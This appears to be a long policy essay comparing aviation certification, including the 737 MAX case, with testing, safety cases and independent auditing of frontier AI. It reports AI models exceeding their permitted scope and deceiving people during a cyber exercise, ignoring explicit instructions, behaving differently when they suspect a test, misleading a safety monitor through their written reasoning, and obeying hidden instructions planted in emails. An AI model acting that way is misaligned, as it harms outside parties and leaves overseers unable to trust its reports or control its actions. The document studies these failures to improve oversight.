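The obstacles so far suggest that certification works in aviation because aircraft, unlike AI systems, have complete specifications. Zietsman makes a narrower version of this argument. He accepts that nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to its requirements, but argues that aviation's discipline could still apply to the documents that instruct an AI system, such as an agent's standing instructions. Such a document should say what success means, how someone will check it, and what events would make the document out of date.

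Zietsman had AI models score 34 existing documents against seven principles of his own. Thirty-two scored below his threshold, and none included an expiry condition. He acknowledges that it is circular to design a test himself and then use it to find a gap. The sample is also small. Still, an expiry condition is easy to check for, and its absence from all 34 documents suggests a real omission.

The broader explanation overstates what aviation achieves. Under DO-178C, a specification is complete when every requirement can be traced to code and tests, and all the code can be traced back to a requirement, but the requirements themselves can still be wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are consistent with that record because the flight-control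 software behaved largely as specified when it pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

Special conditions can fall short in the same way. Boeing calculated that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries overheated in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Zietsman notes a similar weakness in collision avoidance. A network may match its table perfectly, but the proof of safety no longer holds if the aircraft's sensors are less accurate than the table assumes.

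Aviation's main advantage is that its specifications are precise enough to correct. After an accident, the authority can replace a faulty requirement, and manufacturers can write software that follows the new one. This works less well for a frontier model, because changing its instructions does not guarantee a change in its behaviour. A company could tell its email agent never to send contracts to an outside address, define exactly what counts as a contract, and attach a test to the rule. The rule would meet Zietsman's standard, but the agent might still obey a hidden instruction in one email out of a hundred.

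## Testing before release and what it can show

Suppose the developer of the email agent retrains it until it stops obeying hidden instructions in trials, and a certifier will accept at most one leak per 10,000 emails that carry such an instruction. To be reasonably confident that the agent meets that limit, the certifier needs to see it handle about 30,000 of these emails without a leak.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

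If the agent leaks with probability p on each email, it gets through n emails without a leak with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent with a leak rate of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing a 10,000-email test, so a pass is weak evidence of a lower rate. The same agent has only a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-email test. After 30,000 clean emails, the certifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

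The calculation works for any number of independent trials. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with n clean trials at 95% confidence. To support the original limit at 99% confidence, the certifier needs about 46,000 clean emails. If the agent leaks once, the certifier needs about 47,000 emails in total to support the same limit at 95%.

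For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the formula requires three billion hours without such a failure. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 340,000 years. Even the fleet of 1,000 airliners from the earlier example would need 1,000 years.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence about the future than it looks. If a certifier starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then watches a system run for a year without failing, the chance that it will run another year without failing is only one half.

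AI developers have the advantage of being able to run many tests at once. A developer could put three million short questions to a model in a few days, and if none of the answers were failures, the result would support a failure rate of at most one in a million. But 30,000 agent tasks of 20 hours each would take 25 days even with 1,000 copies running at once, and someone would have to check every record for failures the agent did not report.

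### Why aviation does not rely on testing alone

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to measure the reliability of such software without an impractical amount of testing. They concluded that statistical methods could not do this. They found that reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix errors and project the trend forward, also needed far too much testing.

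Another idea was to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But two teams can misread the same ambiguous requirement and make the same mistake. According to the same paper, no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, because the experimenters would have to run the versions long enough to observe joint failures.

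*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a similar 1993 warning by Littlewood and Strigini in its review of software standards. It quotes one standard that omits some reliability prediction methods because they did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

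Aviation engineers therefore combine tests with analysis and redundancy. Suppose a hydraulic pump fails no more than once in 10,000 hours. The manufacturer can support that figure by running 100 pumps on test rigs for about two weeks. If an aircraft has three pumps and needs only one, it will lose all three in the same hour about once in a trillion hours, provided the pumps fail independently. Engineers then look for anything that could stop all three together, such as contaminated fluid, and change the design to prevent it.

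This kind of analysis is possible only if the designers plan for it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers must keep the number of interacting components low and their interactions simple, or nobody can calculate the system's reliability. Failure rates don't capture design errors well, so for those aviation relies on the controlled development that DO-178C requires.

Experience in service adds evidence. In ten years, the 1,000-airliner fleet would fly 30 million hours. If no catastrophic failure occurred in that time, the record would support a limit of one per 10 million hours, which is still 100 times short of the target. Faults and near misses in service can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Manufacturers therefore support the one-in-a-billion figure by argument, because none has measured it directly.

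Unlike an aircraft, a frontier AI model cannot yet be divided into parts with known failure rates, and a new model has no service record. Certifiers therefore have to rely more on tests for AI than for aircraft, although tests of AI are less reliable.

### Where test results stop predicting use

The 3/n formula assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the product will handle in use. An airline can describe its routes and weather in advance, but users of a general-purpose assistant invent new tasks every day. If the 30,000 test emails are all in English, the result puts no upper limit on the leak rate for emails in Polish. Testing 30,000 versions of one email also doesn't count as 30,000 independent trials, because they may all succeed for the same reason.

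Results also depend on how the test is run. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models perform better when testers give them more computing power for a task. A developer with a small testing budget might conclude that a model cannot break into a network when a customer with a larger budget could get it to break in.

Random trials also provide little information about attackers, who search for wordings that defeat a model's safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method that finds such wordings for the best-defended systems, and each wording works on many different requests. Even if a model handled thirty thousand ordinary requests without a failure, this method could still defeat its safeguards. A certifier would learn more by paying skilled attackers and recording how long they took to succeed.

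Evaluation awareness can undermine even a realistic test, since a model that recognises the test might follow rules it would otherwise break. Tests for misbehaviour are especially vulnerable because they must show what a model will do when it has the opportunity, not just what it can do. UK AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem. Running more trials does not solve it, because if the model recognises every test, even a million clean trials measure only how it behaves during tests.

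### What the statistical certificate assumes

*Bounding the Black Box* extrapolates from a bell curve to assess very low failure rates without billions of trials. A public authority publishes the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs beforehand, so another tester can repeat the check and confirm or overturn the certificate.

The authority can divide the permitted risk among different conditions and weight each by how often it occurs. For a car's automatic brakes, the paper lists glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. If glare affected 5% of driving hours and the brakes failed once in every million of those hours, glare would add five failures per 100 million driving hours to the total. The total is complete only if the authority has listed every condition that matters.

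The tool also starts from photographs that the network already classifies correctly, then measures how often small alterations would make it fail. It therefore leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in the original photograph. The braking example sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but the tool measures failures per image, so the limit must be converted before the two can be compared. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If failures were independent and each one counted, the limit per image would be about one in 100 trillion.

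The margin of error is an even greater problem. The tool calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 10,000 photographs and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so even a flawless network could not be certified for a lower failure rate. Reducing the margin to one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs, roughly 500 million times as many as plain failure-free testing needs. The paper describes the formula as "notoriously conservative" and says it might lead developers to abandon safe models. At aviation's failure rates, the formula makes certification impossible in practice.

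In one experiment with random typing errors, the tool's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, even for language models, whose scores often do not fit the bell curve. But those models failed about 6% of the time, which a few thousand ordinary trials could measure, so the experiment does not show that the method works for failures as rare as one in a billion. Where the curve does not fit, the paper suggests choosing a related kind of variation for which it does, such as replacing words with synonyms. A certificate for the email agent might then cover reworded emails but not the new instructions an attacker would write.

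The more useful part of the proposal is that the authority must publish an acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the product. The statistics are manageable for a narrow product with a limit such as one failure in 100. The braking example is a proof of concept, and the paper leaves certification of a real deployed system to future work.

### What the audits of Mythos 5 missed

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group of users in June 2026. In the system card, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and reported the best result yet on an outside benchmark for resisting hidden instructions. In a later version of the card, Anthropic (2026) corrected its summary of the alignment risk (the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions) from "low" to "very low".

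The next month, UK AISI tested how well Mythos 5 and other models could attack a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, after failing to solve the exercise by permitted means, the model tried to tamper with a stranger's software project and used deception to get its changes accepted. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general products were off, so the nine runs do not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

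Anthropic also found four incidents in its own testing, one involving Mythos 5. In each, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their real targets as simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements, and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

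Several experiments led to the new assessment. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not clearly change what it did. It gave up its original route only after a message stated outright that it had reached the live internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

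The length of a task also affected the results. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its permitted targets immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A certifier that tested obedience with short tasks would have seen a rate close to 90%, while a customer who gave the model a day's work might see 40%.

Interviewing the model would have been equally misleading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the UK AISI incident in a simulation after adding up to 16 statements suggesting or confirming that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it usually answered correctly when asked whether this would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack,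 it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The audits missed the problem because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, not because the audits were too small. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, three runs would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time. Tests of other dangers could not substitute for such an exercise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four earlier frontier models, but that result does not show how a model acts when it cannot finish a hacking exercise.

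### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

In October, Anthropic replayed the UK AISI incident from one point in the record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the unauthorised attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better. Possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested.

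Each organisation also built new simulations, and both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst. But their rates for the newer models were very different:

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | UK AISI: reached the final stage of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

A certifier with a limit of 5% would pass Mythos 5.1 on the UK AISI test and reject it on Anthropic's. The results differ partly because Anthropic counted harmful steps such as creating a false identity, while the UK AISI column includes only attempts to complete the attack. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the company warns against treating its rates as estimates for ordinary use.

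Some evidence suggests that training improved the newer models. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than in its earlier models. Adding more exercises in good conduct to the training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that their surroundings were fake, and less likely to do severe harm even when they did. But Anthropic could not find a single cause for the original problem, so it cannot confirm that it has removed the cause.

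The case for evaluation awareness comes from what the models wrote while they worked. Mythos 5 wrote that its conduct might be being tested in only 2% of the UK AISI runs. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. The researchers therefore could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better training.

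Both explanations may be partly right. The newer models behave better in simulations of this kind, but the results don't show how much of the improvement would remain if the models thought the work was real. Comparing only the runs in which a model voiced no suspicion would help a little, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of conduct 45% of the time, though the question may have prompted the idea.

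Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks when it expects no real victims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage of an attack in 32% of the UK AISI runs, and in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated. The test may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. But the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and models can be wrong about being in a simulation, as Mythos 5 was in July.

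Even a score of zero needs interpretation. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the final stage in any run. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the rules, but it is in the group of newer models that often suspected they were being tested. 300 runs without reaching the final stage would normally support an upper limit of 1% on how often Opus 5.5 does so. But these were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and if attempts at the same scenario tend to turn out alike, the limit is closer to 3%. Either limit applies only to simulations like these.

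### Safety cases

Tests alone cannot support a strong claim, so some researchers propose that developers submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The developer starts with the overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. UK AISI began work on safety cases for AI in 2024. The FAA and NASA's study of intent, correctness and innocuity applies similar reasoning to neural networks in aircraft.

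A safety case for the email agent might claim that it sends a contract outside the company at most once for every 10,000 emails with a hidden instruction. The supporting claims could be:

- The model obeys at most one hidden instruction in 100, according to tests on realistic emails.
- When it does obey, a conventional program that checks each recipient against an approved list fails to block the message at most once in 100 attempts, according to tests and a review of the code and the list.
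- The two failures are independent, because the program looks only at the address and never reads the text that misled the model.
- No administrator can add an address to the list without a colleague's approval, according to an inspection of the access settings.

Supporting each limit of one in 100 takes about 300 clean trials, while testing the whole claim directly would take 30,000. The saving depends on independence, which Butler and Finelli found hard to justify assuming for software. Here the program's design gives a reason to accept that assumption. But if the developer replaced the address list with a second AI model that read each email, the same hidden text might mislead both models.

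Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, an AI model, on the record of its Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A safety case that multiplied the model's failure rate by the monitor's, as if the two were independent, would have greatly understated the risk.

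Other safeguards did better. The filters on Anthropic's general products would have flagged more than 40% of the model's actions in each of the three incidents the company studied in detail, and one flag is enough to end a session. So a developer could make a stronger case for a system with these filters than for the model alone. Evaluators can also test such a case by instructing a model to try to get past the safeguards, without having to predict whether it would choose to.

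For weaker models, a developer can argue that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. A developer can no longer make this argument for a model like Mythos 5, and has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well. The evidence for good behaviour comes largely from the kind of tests that missed the problem in June.

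Anthropic already publishes something close to a safety case. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the earlier Mythos Preview, sets out a threat model and specific pathways by which the model could cause harm. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that its simulated attacks had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Because the report lays out an argument, a reviewer can ask whether the conclusion still holds after a correction like that. With only a list of test scores, it would be harder to see that anything depended on the corrected detail.

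A safety case helps a certifier find the weakest evidence, but it cannot supply missing evidence. If no test can yet show whether a system behaves well only when it is observed, the developer has to limit what the system may do or admit that the claim is unsupported. The certifier must also be able to check the evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depend on internal methods or settings unavailable through public access, a practice it considers common in the industry. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

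## Choosing the certifier and keeping it independent

UK AISI is a research organisation inside a British government department, and it could test Mythos 5.1 only with Anthropic's permission. A certifier of frontier models would need a legal right to examine them. It would also need staff who understand the models and lose nothing if they refuse to certify one.

### Four kinds of certifier

| Certifier | Who usually pays | Expertise | Who can refuse |
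|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee set by law | Hard to hire and keep | The agency, if the law gives it a veto |
| Licensed private evaluators | The developer under review | Specialised, but few firms have it | The evaluator can withhold a certificate, which stops a release only if the law requires one |
| Industry-funded body | All developers jointly | Good, if it can match industry salaries | The body, but only if members or the law agree to obey it |
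| The developer's own staff, acting for the regulator | The developer | Closest to the product | The employee can decline to sign, and the regulator can take the decision back |

Supporters of the first two options disagree mainly about expertise. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that most governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with new kinds of model. They also want to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. They would have private auditors do most of the work, while the government sets minimum standards and punishes negligent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology, by contrast, thinks a government team could cope because there are so few frontier developers. Anthropic would start with private evaluators but build up a government service that might eventually replace them.

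An industry-funded body, such as the one Hassabis proposes, stops any single developer from controlling the budget. The developers could still weaken it together, since they all gain from easier standards. Aviation depends on the last option, even though it looks the least independent.

### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme authorises a group of employees within a company to make certification findings on the FAA's behalf. An engineer in Boeing's group might receive a test report from the company's landing-gear department, check it against the rules and sign a finding that the design complies. Boeing pays the engineer, but the engineer legally represents the FAA while making the finding. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate and audits the group.

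The FAA delegates because it could not do all the work itself. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* on the travel blog View from the Wing. Boeing's engineers also know design details that an outsider would need months to learn. Delegation should free the FAA's own specialists to work on new and dangerous features.

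Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual manufacturers' employees, who dealt directly with FAA engineers. The organisational programme, which the FAA created in 2005, let Boeing choose the employees and put them under its own managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's September 2020 investigation report.

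### How the 737 MAX's software grew

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

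The first version of MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when the wing met the oncoming air at a steep angle and the g-force was high. It could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, after test flights revealed similar handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight. Low-speed manoeuvres do not produce high g-forces, so Boeing removed that condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed. MCAS could now act repeatedly in ordinary flight on a reading from a single sensor.

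Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. If Boeing had used that rating, the design could not have relied on one sensor, because certification rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe.

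### What the FAA knew

The Transportation Department's inspector general, who reviewed the certification in 2020 and 2021, found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system. FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had later expanded it, but the agency's key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. The FAA had also delegated more of the detailed review to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

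Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. In March 2016, its chief technical pilot asked FAA officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed without knowing that Boeing had expanded the software. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

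The House committee found that some employees representing the FAA knew about the slow reaction in the simulator and did not report it. Another agreed to postpone repairing a warning light until 2020. The light, which should have shown when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the fleet. The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had overruled the agency's specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

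### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail surface. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

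On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff. The crew switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it with the hand wheel. They restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### The 2020 reforms and Boeing's authority today

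Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve each new member of a large manufacturer's delegated group and give members an adviser at the agency.
- Company supervisors who interfere with the group's work face civil penalties.
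- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

Pressure on the group continued. FAA investigators found that a Boeing employee had urged a member to approve a 737 MAX so that it could be delivered on time, after the member had concluded that it did not meet the standards. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine, the legal maximum, for this and other violations from September 2023 to February 2024, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that Boeing could absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. During the same period, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 because Boeing had delivered the plane without four bolts.

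After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. But the MCAS failure involved a different power, because the danger in the two crashes lay in the aircraft's design, not in how Boeing had built each one. Boeing kept its wider authorisation, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025.

In August 2023, the FAA tried to let Boeing issue the certificates again. The inspector general found that the FAA had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787, according to View from the Wing. In the next attempt, which began in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates on alternating weeks and compared their findings. After eight months of similar results, the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing from July 20, 2026, while continuing its own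 inspections and audits.

The comparison gave the FAA better evidence than three inspections could. But Boeing's staff knew the agency was watching, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they will act when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing results.

An AI regulator could delegate routine work in the same way. Developers' employees might run a published set of tests on its behalf, while the agency repeated a random sample of them. Judging whether a new capability is dangerous is much harder to delegate, so a law modeled on the 2020 Act would leave few important findings to the developer's staff.

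### Who evaluates AI in late 2026

The two best-known government testers are UK AISI and CAISI in the United States. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic refused UK AISI early access to the model but granted it to similar American organisations. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI had not tested before release. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. At about the same time, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

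Developers control more than evaluators' access. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that when UK AISI and Anthropic interpret the same evidence differently, Anthropic's interpretation determines by default whether a model ships.

METR, a nonprofit, is the most prominent private evaluator. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. By August, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It also disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such incidents matter to developers because attackers could get at their secrets through an evaluator with deep access.

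METR also ran a joint exercise on the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic compared its plan to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the arrangement.

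The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An Accenture reviewer who angered Anthropic could put the joint business at risk as well as the review contract.

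METR's arrangement is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Other evaluators get less access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

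OpenAI began with a three-week pilot in July and August. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and both worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to Soni and Mehraj in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

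| Evaluator and company | People and time | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two people, three weeks | A broad summary; they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Its own findings; it may publicly dispute narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
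| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's terms include an unusual restriction on publishing problems that OpenAI employees report to its team. Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This guards against publishing office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that might have exposed the MCAS simulator result.

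Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of the four organisations but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. He hopes the company will treat them as a first step.

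### Four levels of assurance

The central proposal of *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is that every audit should state one of four assurance levels, so that readers can judge how much the audit can establish and what the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
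| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and all relevant staff and records | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
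| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's (2025) review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible when they wrote. They describe the cost figures as very uncertain.

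If the FAA's review of MCAS had been an AI audit, level 1 would not have been enough, because an auditor at that level largely accepts what the company says, and the FAA's engineers were working from an outdated description of the software. At level 2, the auditor interviews staff and repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which might have uncovered the ten-second reaction if the sample had included that test. METR's access at Anthropic has some features of level 2 but falls short of level 3, which requires that the auditor have full access to the models and be paid by someone other than the company under review.

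The paper also recommends auditing the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. The auditor may have examined the best-behaved of many models, or one whose filters the developer later loosened. Two parts that are safe alone, like the email agent and the payment system, may be dangerous together. And even if the public website is secure, a thief could steal the weights from a poorly protected research computer.

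Other industries offer useful methods and warnings. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems. These testers look for unexpected weaknesses instead of working through a checklist, and often help repair what they find. Financial auditors show that outsiders can examine commercial secrets without publishing them. But the collapses of Enron and Wirecard show the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which auditors do not promise.

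Brundage and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest. The official findings support this but also point to a failure inside the government. FAA flight-test staff knew about the expanded software, but the engineers responsible for certifying it did not. Replacing Boeing's delegated staff with outside auditors would not have fixed that failure.

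Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that sell or perform AI assessments, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and UL Solutions, which descends from the laboratory that certified aircraft for insurers in the 1920s. These organisations would gain from a rule requiring audits, which is a reason for caution about the case for using private auditors rather than a government agency. This conflict of interest does not affect the paper's account of what each level can detect.

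### Preventing evaluator shopping

Evaluator shopping happens when a developer looks for the evaluator that will demand the least testing and judge most generously, and it doesn't require a bribe. Suppose one firm demands 30,000 trials of the email agent and another accepts 300. If the developer chooses between them, the stricter firm loses the contract and may relax its demands next time. Paying the same fee whatever the verdict does not remove this pressure, because the evaluator still wants to be hired again.

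Anthropic suggests that an agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random, especially in high-stakes cases. The developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again. But random assignment needs several firms that can do the work, and very few can test for both biological weapons and sabotage by a model. Each new evaluator must also learn the company's systems from the beginning, and more outsiders see its secrets. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning an evaluator for several years and then replacing it.

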